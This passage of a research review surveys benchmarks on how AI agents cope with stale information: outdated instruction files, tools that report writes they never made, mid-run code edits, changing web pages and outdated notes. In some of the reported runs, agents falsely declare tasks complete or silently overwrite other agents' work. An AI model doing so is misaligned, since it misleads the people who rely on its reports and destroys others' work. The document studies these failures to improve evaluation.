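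The agents used the stale procedure in 55 of 80 runs but went to the stale file location in none of 84 runs. The wrong location was in their context, but none of the tasks required the file, so the second result doesn't show that agents are good at spotting outdated locations.

Removing a line worked less well than correcting it. Without the test command, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests. Without the procedure, the agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs.

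In the 133 runs where agents used an outdated path from a stale line, they found the current location 130 times, but only 21 of their final reports mentioned the mismatch. None of these reports suggested correcting the instruction, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents had only been asked to fix a bug, so they weren't disobeying, but the next agent to need the line would run into the same problem.

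Rereading is also a less reliable signal in these cases. The instruction file did not change during the run, so reading it again would have returned the same wrong text. To discover the error, the agent had to look at the folders the file described. An evaluator who counts any second look at the instruction file as a check would be counting something that could not have revealed the error.

### Benchmark tools that report changes they did not make

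False information can come from the benchmark itself, as well as from a neglected document like the one in the instruction-file study. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares what agents are told tools do with what the tools' code does. It examines 34 tools from four benchmarks, all of them supposed to change something, and confirms seven defects in the tools and one problem in a grader.

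The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated electronic health record. The agent's requests to read data reach the record, but the software only checks the format of its requests to write data. It then tells the agent that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", although it hasn't changed the record. The benchmark's developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the text the agent sees doesn't disclose it.

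Suppose the agent orders a blood test for a patient and receives a message that gives it good reason to believe the order is in the record. That belief is false from the start. If the agent checks the record, it finds no order and may submit it a second time or report a problem. An agent that trusts the message and stops does neither, so the benchmark can put careful agents at a disadvantage. Someone who compares the agent's beliefs with the record would find a mismatch, but the benchmark caused it.

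The grader misses this because it treats the success message as evidence. Of the 150 tasks that involve a write, it grades 60 entirely from the transcript. In the other 90, it reads some live data but still judges the write from the transcript. The published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. They therefore measure how often an agent sent the right request, not whether a record changed.

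Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar fault in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. When an agent asks a banking tool to stop a scheduled payment from recurring, the tool ignores that change but replies that it has updated the payment. At least 5 of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change something do not do what they are supposed to do.

This figure is for AgentDojo only. The researchers picked two of the other benchmarks because they already knew of defects in them, so the audit does not show how common such defects are in general. Their automatic checker also missed most of the defects they inserted to test it, so a tool that passes may still be faulty. They don't claim that any defect changed a particular published score.

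Evaluators can make similar mistakes when they build tests with changing information. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own system, 7 of which had already affected runs with recorded verdicts. They later had another AI agent create corrupted run records to test their checks. The checks caught 25 of 39 and accepted 12 as clean, although the team disputes some of the expected verdicts.

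### Grading by the final state

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares the environment before and after each run instead of relying on success messages. The agents write code that operates replicas of Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (projects) and Google Calendar, and each replica stores its state in database tables. The grader copies all the tables at the start and end of the run, then lists every row the agent added, deleted or modified.

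Each task comes with a set of expected changes, such as the deletion of one file and a new tag on another. Any other change sets the task's score to zero, apart from changes to fields the task's designers chose to ignore, such as timestamps. An agent that makes eight of ten expected changes but also deletes something unrelated scores zero. The actions an agent takes to reach the final result don't affect the score. Without documentation for the services, nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 across 224 tasks.

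In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a research hub. It used the wrong part of the Box service, got empty responses and declared the task complete. A grader that relied on the agent's report would have passed the run, but comparing the tables shows that the required changes are missing.

Comparing the two copies of the tables may not reveal that an agent created an entry and then deleted it. The comparison also does not show whether an agent never looked or looked and misjudged. In *Agent-Diff*, only the agent changes the environment. An evaluator who wanted to add a silent change would have to list it among the expected changes, because otherwise the grader would attribute it to the agent.

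*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also grades the final state and visible effects such as sent messages, but its tasks start in an environment that is already partly finished, outdated or contradictory. It has 362 tasks from 17 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of seven models released by spring 2026, completed 45.3% of the tasks.

In one scenario, somebody has set up the next step of a software release incorrectly. The agent has to find the outdated entry, remove it, create the right one and add a matching calendar event. No model completed more than 17.4% of these tasks. A common failure was to remove the old entry without replacing it, or to add the new one without removing the old one.

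In another scenario, a release is already under way. The task and calendar entry are correct, and the agent should add only the missing handover file and email. Some agents create everything from scratch and fail because they leave duplicates. Success rates ranged from 17% for Kimi K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to whether a model checks what already exists before it acts.

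Both scenarios place entries in the environment before the agent starts, outdated ones in the first and correct ones in the second. The agent has not read a correct value that later became outdated, so a failure does not show that it relied on a stale observation. It may have assumed that the workspace was empty or, in the first scenario, read the outdated entry and taken it to be current. To test for reliance on stale observations, an evaluator would have to change an entry after the agent has read it.

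## Experiments that change code while an agent is working on it

Code is convenient for experiments on outdated beliefs because a project has tests that objectively check the agent's work and a version history with thousands of real changes. Cases in an early benchmark came from such histories. In later experiments, the code is edited during the run or several agents work on the same project.

### Functions that have fallen behind their project

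*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a collaborator on shared code, whether a person or an agent, as "out of sync" if any one of three conditions holds: the collaborator doesn't know about an update made after the task began, its belief about the project differs from the project's actual state, or work based on that belief fails. The first condition is very broad. If a colleague corrects a typo in the documentation while an agent repairs a date parser, the agent is out of sync, even though nothing it relies on has changed.

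SyncBench, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, uses 21 popular Python projects. To create a case, they go back through a function's Git history until they find a version that makes the project's tests fail, then put that version into the otherwise current project. The agent has to repair the mismatch. The old function is the one under test in half of the evaluated cases, and in the other half it is something the tested code imports, so the agent has to trace the dependency first.

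One case comes from Requests, a library for fetching web pages. The old version of a function accepts two arguments and the current one accepts four, so calls from the rest of the library fail, which causes 131 tests to fail.

The method produced 24,332 cases, which filtering reduced to 8,461. Guo and colleagues tested agents on 300 of these to limit the cost. Each agent had 30 turns to recover, which required its code to give the same test results as the up-to-date project. Working alone, the two Llama 3.1 agents recovered in at most 2.67% of cases, GPT-4o in 4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 28.18%. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

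Claude identified the outdated function in 56.35% of cases, twice as often as it fully recovered. In another version of the experiment, agents could question a simulated colleague who knew about the update and the solution. They spent at most 4.86% of their turns on questions, but Claude's recovery rate still rose to 33.70%. GPT-4o mini, which recovered in about 4% of cases on its own, reached 86.33% when it received the colleague's full instructions at the start. Those instructions explained the repair as well as the change, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the earlier failure came from not knowing about the update and how much came from a lack of programming skill.

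SyncBench tests whether agents can recover from a problem more than whether they notice it. The published examples include a log of failing tests, which clearly shows that something is wrong. Guo and colleagues can also generate cases in which the old function still passes the tests, so an agent would have to notice the problem without that warning, but they left these cases out of the evaluation. The old function is also in the project itself, so rereading the file returns the old text, and the agent's context contains no stale observation.

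### A simulated user who edits the same code

Tan and colleagues present SWE-Touch in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*. In the main experiment, while an agent repairs a bug, a simulated user makes a plausible edit nearby that conflicts with the repair. The experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests that a correct repair has to pass.

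To decide where the edit should go, Tan and colleagues had GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 attempt every task and recorded the lines each model read and changed. They looked for overlap between the attempts, favoring lines the models had changed over lines they had only read. They based the location on changed lines for 174 tasks, on read lines for 24, and on the official repair for the last two.

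A separate agent based on GPT 5.5 then wrote the edit, using the bug report, the official repair and the tests. It was instructed to make a confident developer's mistake instead of obvious sabotage. The official repair alone had to pass the tests, the edit alone had to fail them, and the two together had to fail as well. The last requirement prevents an agent from succeeding by making the official repair and leaving the edit in place. Of the 192 edits, 150 met all three requirements. The other 42 changed the code so that the official repair no longer fitted, but Tan and colleagues used them anyway. The average edit changed seven lines. In the remaining eight tasks, the user only sent messages.

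In one task from Django, a web framework, a function that renames a certain kind of record saves it to the default database instead of the one the caller chose. The fix is to name the chosen database in the save command. The user's edit, a few lines above, makes the function exit early for every database except the default, so the fixed command never runs when the caller chooses a different one.

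The harness applies the edit just after the agent runs a command that reads or changes the relevant lines, so what the agent has just read is already out of date. The harness can do this up to three times per run, reapplying the same edit if it still fits the code. Each time, it also delivers a user message written by GPT-4o, and these messages become firmer. The user first asks the agent to continue from the edit, then claims to have checked the code already, and finally insists that the agent stop reverting the edit. The edit never took effect in 6.4% of the 5,399 scored runs. Tan and colleagues kept these runs in the results, which makes their estimate of the harm conservative.

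The agents in SWE-Touch worked through a plain command line. Other harnesses offer more protection. For example, the one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) rejects an edit if the file has changed outside the agent's control since the agent last read it in full. Under that rule, a SWE-Touch agent would have had to reread the changed file before using the editing tool on it again.

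### How much the edits hurt

Nine models each attempted all 200 tasks three times with the user's edits and three times without. The table shows the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final code passes all the required tests.

| Model | Without edits (%) | With edits (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
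| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The mean loss was 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models' losses were small enough that they could be due to chance, since Claude's score without edits had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across its three runs. GPT 5.5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the edits, but Claude did almost as well without that advantage.

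The edits also changed the models' ranking. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third to eighth, while GLM 5.1 rose from seventh to fourth. Six of the nine models started within about six points of one another, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

Tan and colleagues also compared results task by task, counting a task as solved if a model solved it in at least two of its three runs. Across the nine models, 215 results went from solved to unsolved under the edits and 71 went from unsolved to solved, a net loss of 144 out of 1,800 results. An edit can help by drawing attention to the right part of the code, but many of the 71 improvements are probably due to chance. If so, some of the 215 failures are too.

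A smaller extension used 25 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, two benchmarks with longer programming tasks. Official repairs change 13 lines on average in SWE-bench Verified, 361 in SWE-Bench Pro and 730 in DeepSWE. The mean loss was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but on DeepSWE Claude lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8. With two runs of 25 tasks, however, a single failed run lowers a model's score by 2 points. Two of the other models solved no DeepSWE tasks even without the edits, so their scores could not fall.

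The edits in the longer tasks were also timed differently. They came after the agent had run 25%, 50% and 75% of the number of commands that the same model had used without interference, whether or not the agent had read the code being changed. The results on longer tasks are therefore weaker evidence about outdated beliefs than those of the main experiment.

### Messages, silent edits and helpful edits

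The user in SWE-Touch changes the code, argues for the change and interrupts the agent, and any of these could hurt the agent's performance. To separate the effects of the code change and the argument, Tan and colleagues ran four models again, once in each of several conditions. The table shows the change in resolve rate in percentage points.

| Model | Messages only | Silent edits | Edits with messages |
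|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |

Messages alone had no consistent effect. Silent edits lowered every model's score, by 4.3 points on average, and edits with messages lowered scores by an average of 4.6 points. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the changed code rather than the user's persuasion. However, each condition was run only once, one point equals two tasks, and only MiniMax M2.7's losses are clearly larger than the usual variation between runs.

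Announcing the edits helped less than might be expected, but the messages were not neutral. They defended the edits, and some described them wrongly. In the Django task, the third message to MiniMax M2.7 presented the corrected save command as the user's own change, although the previous message had credited the agent with it. Neither message mentioned the early exit. The experiment therefore can't show whether a short, accurate notice would have helped.

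Tan and colleagues tested the effect of interruption by replacing the conflicting edit with a helpful one, a small part of the official repair that doesn't fix the bug by itself. Across seven models with three runs each, the resolve rate fell by an average of only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with the conflicting edits.

The helpful edit arrived only once, whereas the conflicting one could arrive three times. Repetition doesn't explain the whole gap, because MiniMax M2.7 lost 12 points after a single conflicting edit with its message, the same as after three. It lost 16.5 points after five. A more serious weakness is that a helpful edit does part of the agent's work, which could offset some of the harm from the interruption. An edit that neither helped nor hurt the repair would have been a better control.

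### Unaware or obedient?

Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to agents' limited awareness of a changing workspace. They examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without the user's edits. GPT 5.5 classified each failure twice without being told which model had produced it. The two classifications agreed in 93.9% of cases, and a third classification settled the rest. The user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of the runs. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected behaviour.

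Both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting code in more than 70% of their failures, while Claude kept it in only 17.2%. Across just nine models, those that revised or removed the edit more often also tended to lose fewer points (rank correlation 0.80), but the revision rates cover only failed runs. The correlation also doesn't show that revising or removing the edit prevents losses, because more capable models may do this more often and lose fewer points for other reasons.

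The larger problem with this reading is that an agent can notice an edit and still keep it. In the audited runs, the user told the agent about the edit, usually three times, and asked it to leave the edit alone. An agent that complied may have known what the file contained. It could not satisfy both the bug report and the user's request, and the benchmark counts obeying the user as a failure.

Qwen 3.7 Max seems to have obeyed in a task from the astronomy library Astropy. Its understanding of the file was accurate: after rereading the file, it listed the user's block and noted that "this should stay".

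In GLM 5.1's run on the Django task, the agent corrected the save command, displayed the file and ran some tests. It issued only one editing command, so it never removed the early exit. The record doesn't show whether it overlooked the early exit or left it in because the user had asked it to.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a different mistake in another Django task. It checked the file again after receiving a notice, but searched too narrowly to find the change. The user had inserted a block just below the faulty line, and Claude mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection (text planted to give an agent unauthorised instructions). It searched only for the faulty line, found it unchanged and concluded that the claimed fix did not exist. It then repaired the line correctly but left three copies of the user's block below it.

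A separate sample of 90 runs, roughly half of them successful, also suggests that not rechecking the code doesn't fully explain the failures. Agents opposed the user's last edit in 64 runs and kept or extended it in 25. The median run contained 17 read commands after that edit but only one test. Those reads could be of any file, so the agent may not have seen the changed lines. Agents still failed in 18 of the 64 runs in which they opposed the edit.

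The silent condition is the most relevant to unnoticed change because nobody asks the agent to keep anything. Its losses of 1.0 to 9.5 points are the best evidence in SWE-Touch that an unannounced edit can harm an agent's work. However, an agent in this condition may still reread the file and mistake the user's lines for original code. The failure audit covers only runs with messages, so we don't know in what share of silent failures the agent never looked at the file again. Someone could find out by checking the command logs to see whether the agent displayed the edited lines before it finished.

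### Agents that share a repository

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give two agents separate requests from different developers. In their contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code, and combining two correct solutions fails. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capitalization, while the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. One solution can satisfy both developers, but each agent sees only its own request.

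When Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests as a single agent, it completed 62% of the contradictory tasks. Two Claude agents that worked in parallel, unaware of each other, completed 16%. Telling each agent that the other existed raised this to 26%, an increase that was not statistically significant. When the second agent instead started from the first one's finished code, they completed 54%, using about the same number of tokens. Six other combinations of model and harness showed a similar pattern, averaging 19% in parallel and 60% with a hand-off.

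The parallel agents worked on separate copies, which the evaluators merged at the end, so neither agent's files changed while it worked. Each agent wrongly assumed that its copy represented the project its code would join. The hand-off's success suggests that agents can often accommodate another agent's changes if they see those changes before starting.

Messages between the parallel agents often came too late to have this effect. Recipients left about a third of them unread, and they read only 21–23% before making their first edit, because they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. *CooperBench* (2026) also pairs coding agents and shows them messages automatically, but Mediratta and colleagues report that those agents still departed from what they had agreed.

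Information about earlier changes can even do harm. When agents that took turns could see the history of each other's edits, they overwrote each other's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without the history. The transcripts suggest that an agent often compared the other's edits with its own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. In SWE-Touch, by contrast, many agents kept a bad edit that a user had defended. Agents evidently judge a change partly by who made it, which can mislead them into replacing useful work or keeping bad edits.

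Two other systems let agents edit the same files live. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) uses a shared workspace that merges edits automatically and lets agents claim files and announce what they are doing. With models that ran reliably in this workspace, two agents abandoned fewer programming tasks than one. Cho and Lee attribute this more to the coordination than to the parallel work or the merging. The number of abandoned tasks doesn't show whether any agent relied on outdated code.

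*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* has more direct evidence from a test of its version checks, which reject edits based on outdated reads. Agents filled in missing function bodies in 16 Python libraries, and the score was the average share of tests passed per library. Teams of up to four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 65.4% in a shared workspace where they were told to keep to their own files but nothing enforced this. The paper reports that agents often broke this rule and silently overwrote each other's work. Teams with separate copies of the code scored 63.8%, and teams using the full system scored 82.5%.

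The full system also has agents leave comments explaining the purpose of their code, so the rejections may not account for the whole gain. The benefit of teamwork depended on the model. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower with the full system than as a single agent (70.5% versus 75.3%), as did DeepSeek V4 Pro (63.2% versus 65.2%), although both passed more tests in total as teams.

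## Experiments with changing services, web pages and elapsed time

A share price, a train's delay or an inbox can change at any moment, whereas a source file usually stays the same until somebody edits it. Often an agent's only clue that something has changed is how much time has passed. Experiments with such services range from a single decision about one tool call to series of 32 connected tasks.

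### Whether to call a tool again

TicToc, the dataset that Cheng and colleagues built, tests whether a model can decide when to repeat a tool call. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result would answer if it were still correct, and the model must either answer from the context or call the tool again. It can reuse an airline's baggage allowance from three minutes ago, but it should check a restaurant's waiting time again after three hours.

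The 76 scenarios fall into three groups by how fast the information changes. Each conversation appears in three versions, which differ only in the time before the last question. The table shows the average gaps.

| How the information changes | Scenarios | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or never (regulations, baggage rules) | 29 | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
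| From time to time (hotel rooms, trail conditions) | 25 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within seconds or minutes (share prices, patients' vital signs) | 22 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Cheng and colleagues wrote four example conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more from these. After GPT-4.1 and human reviewers removed the poor ones, 1,864 remained. Each was used with all three gaps, giving 5,592 samples. In some conversations, the user only wants information, such as a comparison of two items looked up earlier. In others, the agent has also tried to change something. For example, a user may retry a failed booking, which makes sense only if a place has since become free.

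At least five people judged each sample on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 samples with a mean below 0.5 or above 2.5, so the test leaves out the 46% on which people were less sure. The paper gives the sizes of the two groups as 1,112 and 1,904, but its account of which group wanted the tool contradicts its own scale. This matters little for the main score, which gives both groups equal weight:

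score = ½ · (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

When people wanted a tool call, a sample counts as a TP if the model made one and an FN if it didn't. When people wanted a direct answer, a sample counts as a TN if the model answered directly and an FP if it called the tool. A model that guesses or never calls the tool scores 50%.

The standard here is human judgement about whether a check is sensible. The conversations are not connected to a live service, so a model that skips a check never gets a wrong price or loses a booking as a result.

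### Timestamps, reminders and training

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and smaller open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how long the gap was, and most scored close to 50%, with the best just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%.

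Date arithmetic does not seem to be the main obstacle. When the harness also gave the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most about 4 points.

The timestamps led most models to call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call. Suppose a model calls the tool in 30% of the cases where people wanted a call and 20% of the cases where they didn't, for a score of 55%. If timestamps raise these rates to 60% and 50%, the score is still 55%, because the model has become more cautious but no better at distinguishing the cases where a call is worthwhile.

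Models also called tools more often as conversations grew longer, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues found this both among conversations with gaps of about three minutes and among those with gaps of about three days. They suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how much time has passed. That would be unreliable for a long-running agent, because a long wait may take up only one turn.

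The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models suggests that they ignored the timestamps more often than they miscalculated. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and between 9% and 16% contained any word about time. Reasoning barely improved the scores. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 61% of the unwanted calls followed reasoning that had concluded the model should answer directly, although this mismatch was much rarer in the larger models.

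Reminding models in general terms that the environment might be dynamic, and advising them to be aware of elapsed time, had little or no effect. A longer prompt with rules and examples substantially helped o3 and o4-mini, but few of the others. Training with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the response people preferred over the one they rejected, worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters this way on 50 scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

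The 26 test scenarios were new to the models, but their conversations and time gaps came from the same process as the training data. Part of the gain may therefore reflect the dataset's conventions, such as gaps that cluster around three minutes or three days. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models judge elapsed time.

### Between reading a page and clicking on it

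A fresh reading is usually good enough in TicToc, but a live web page can change between the agent's check and its action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. The page loads and the agent chooses an article, but an advertisement appears over part of the same area before the agent clicks, so the click lands on the advertisement.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents in 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changes, for instance when an image carousel moves to the next picture. In seven, a price or another value changes. For example, an agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it. In the remaining two, a one-time password or a timed challenge expires before the agent submits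 its answer.

The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. All 15 successes came from Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use in the five layout cases. These three agents address a button or link by its identity on the page instead of its screen position. If the link moves, the click still reaches it, and if it disappears, the action usually fails without hitting something else. A fourth agent, Midscene, also reads the page's structure but clicks on screen positions, and it failed in every case. Addressing elements by identity doesn't help when the ticket's price changes, because the "buy" button is still the right button.

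Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to fall between the agent's reading and its action, so these failures do not give an error rate for everyday browsing. The results show what agents do when a page changes in that interval. The five real websites show that such changes occur, but not how often.

The proposed remedy is to check for page changes just before the agent acts. While the model is thinking, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If it has recorded a relevant change by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's sample browser agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. The check reduced the number of failed cases from 14 to zero. A warning in the prompt to be careful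 about page updates made no measurable difference.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the time in which the page could change unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. On a page that changes at random once every 30 seconds on average, the chance of a change in that time would fall from about 28% to 0.4%. Some risk remains because browsers offer no way to check and click as a single, uninterruptible step.

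However, the 0% covers only wrong actions, not whether the agent completed its tasks. An agent that stops because a ticket price has changed avoids a bad purchase, but one that stops because a password has expired still hasn't logged the user in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor also reacts to harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, and can interrupt the agent needlessly. An agent that stopped at every change might rarely act on a page that changes often.

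A similar interval lies between two tool calls when the second relies on what the first returned. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such intervals in TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two calls. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and judged that a change between calls could undermine 56 of the tasks. An agent that finds a free hour in a calendar and then books a meeting relies on nobody else taking that hour in between. Lilienthal and Hong didn't change anything during the runs, so 56 is the number of tasks where such an error could occur, not the number of errors observed.

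With GPT-4o as the agent, joining two tools into one that runs both steps without going back to the model shortened the interval between the steps. In the Slack tasks, the average interval fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The model can't consider the first result before the second step runs, so a combined tool suits steps that follow a fixed rule better than steps that need judgement. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

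All the remedies together lowered the share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems low given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable, so it may count only the sequences that an automatic detector flagged. The detector caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans, and 14% of 55 is about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66.

### A clock that runs while the model thinks

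*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, where messages arrive and events happen on a schedule whether or not the agent acts. The clock keeps running while the model generates its response, so more has happened by the time a slow model acts.

The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, of which 320 are variants of others with noise added or apps replaced by other agents. The Adaptability and Time scenarios are the most relevant to change. In one Adaptability scenario, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if she replies with a different time or place. In one Time scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and orders one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

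A program uses a reference list to check the content and, where relevant, the order and timing of every action that changes something. Agents can read as much as they like without penalty. On 450 runs that people had also graded, the program's grades matched theirs in 98% of cases.

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, and Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking did best on Adaptability, also with 42.1%. The harness notifies agents of important events before their next step, so the Adaptability score mostly measures how they respond to announced changes. An agent that fails may, for example, have read a friend's reply and handled it badly.

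No model scored above 8.5% on the Time tasks, and more reasoning lowered GPT-5's score. The table compares GPT-5's results on these tasks with its results on Execution tasks, which require long sequences of actions without tight deadlines.

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Execution (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 0.0 |

Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time tasks without counting the time the models spent generating text. Scores rose from 0.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high effort, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking. Since only the delay differed, this is good evidence that slow responses caused many of the failures. It is weaker evidence about outdated beliefs, because an agent that orders the cab two minutes late may know what has happened and have just missed the deadline. The models date from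 2025 or earlier, and a faster model of equal ability would do better on these tasks.

### Waiting for something to happen

Gaia2's agents receive notifications, but agents in *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) have to notice changes on their own. The benchmark has 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, including an email program, a trading site and a music service. In one task, the agent watches a jobs page, applies if a new role requires experience with the software Kubernetes, and tells the user. A script adds emails, posts or price movements over ten minutes, and the event the agent is waiting for comes at a random time.

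In 38 tasks, the agent only has to report the event after it has happened. In another 42, it has to act, or open items to find out whether the event has happened, and a query of the application's database checks the result. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. These tasks guard against an agent that always reports success just before time runs out.

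About half of the tasks with an event require a change relative to the start, such as three more emails in the junk folder. For these tasks, the agent needs its old observation as a baseline even after it is outdated. A harness that deletes outdated observations would remove that baseline.

Maldaner and colleagues gave the same browser agent one of two waiting tools. The first, called sleep, pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds, and the agent must then inspect the page again. The second, wait_for, runs a program that compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second and calls the model only when something new appears. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting. The longer runs spread the same events over up to 40 minutes.

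| Maximum length and tool | Tasks passed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, wait_for | 75 of 100 | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| 10 minutes, sleep | 68 of 100 | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| 40 minutes, wait_for | 69 of 100 | $0.48 | 54.8 s |
| 40 minutes, sleep | 56 of 100 | $4.65 | 38.9 s |

Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only 5 to 10 seconds or not at all, so longer waits required many more model calls, and one run cost $31.15. With wait_for, most checks cost almost nothing because they didn't call the model. However, wait_for didn't improve results in every case. In the ten-minute runs, GPT-5.4 passed 50% of the tasks that required action when it used wait_for and 60% when it used sleep. GPT-4o and the small Qwen 3.5 9B passed between 46 and 49 tasks with either tool.

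Most of the failures with sleep in the 40-minute runs came from agents that stopped too early. In the shorter runs, GPT-5.4 sometimes told the user that it had checked for a message and found none, then ended the task. Its belief about the inbox was correct at that moment, but it wrongly treated the message's absence as final.

Most conditions in SentinelBench stay true once they are met, so an agent that checks late can still detect them. An email that arrived eight minutes ago, for example, is still in the inbox. Maldaner and colleagues leave short-lived opportunities, such as a share price that briefly dips below a limit, for future versions. An earlier design, described in Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, varies the interval between checks so that agents can monitor something for hours or days, but SentinelBench runs end after 40 minutes.

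### Notes that stop being true

An agent that works in the same environment for many tasks can save notes on what it learns, and these notes then become outdated. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* introduced ReScopeBench in November 2026, which tests whether agents correct the parts of their notes that have become false and keep the rest. The benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a railway ticket office and a file system. Each agent works through a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks in one application. It starts every task with a fresh conversation but keeps its notes and can search its history.

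The 26 silent changes include cancelled trains with replacements, new pricing rules and transferred permissions. Each change makes some of what the agent has learned false. Tool calls use up a limited budget, so an agent can't rediscover everything for each task.

Programs grade the tasks. After every task, a separate judge, GPT-6 Astra, compares the agent's notes with a private list of facts that are currently true. The researchers ran 20 models on each series twice, once with notes and history and once with both erased between tasks. The table shows five of the models, with all scores out of 100. The last column is the average share of newly changed facts that the notes stated correctly after the first affected task.

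| Model | Tasks, without notes | Tasks, with notes | First task after a change, with notes | Changed facts correct in notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

Notes helped a lot overall, even though some became false. The first task after a change might be harder for other reasons, so comparing runs with and without notes is more informative than looking at the fall in scores alone. When a change affected where things were or how they were connected, the advantage from notes shrank by 36 points but had almost fully recovered by the fourth affected task. When a change affected which tools worked, the advantage shrank by about as much, and by the fourth affected task it was still 8.7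 points below its level before the change.

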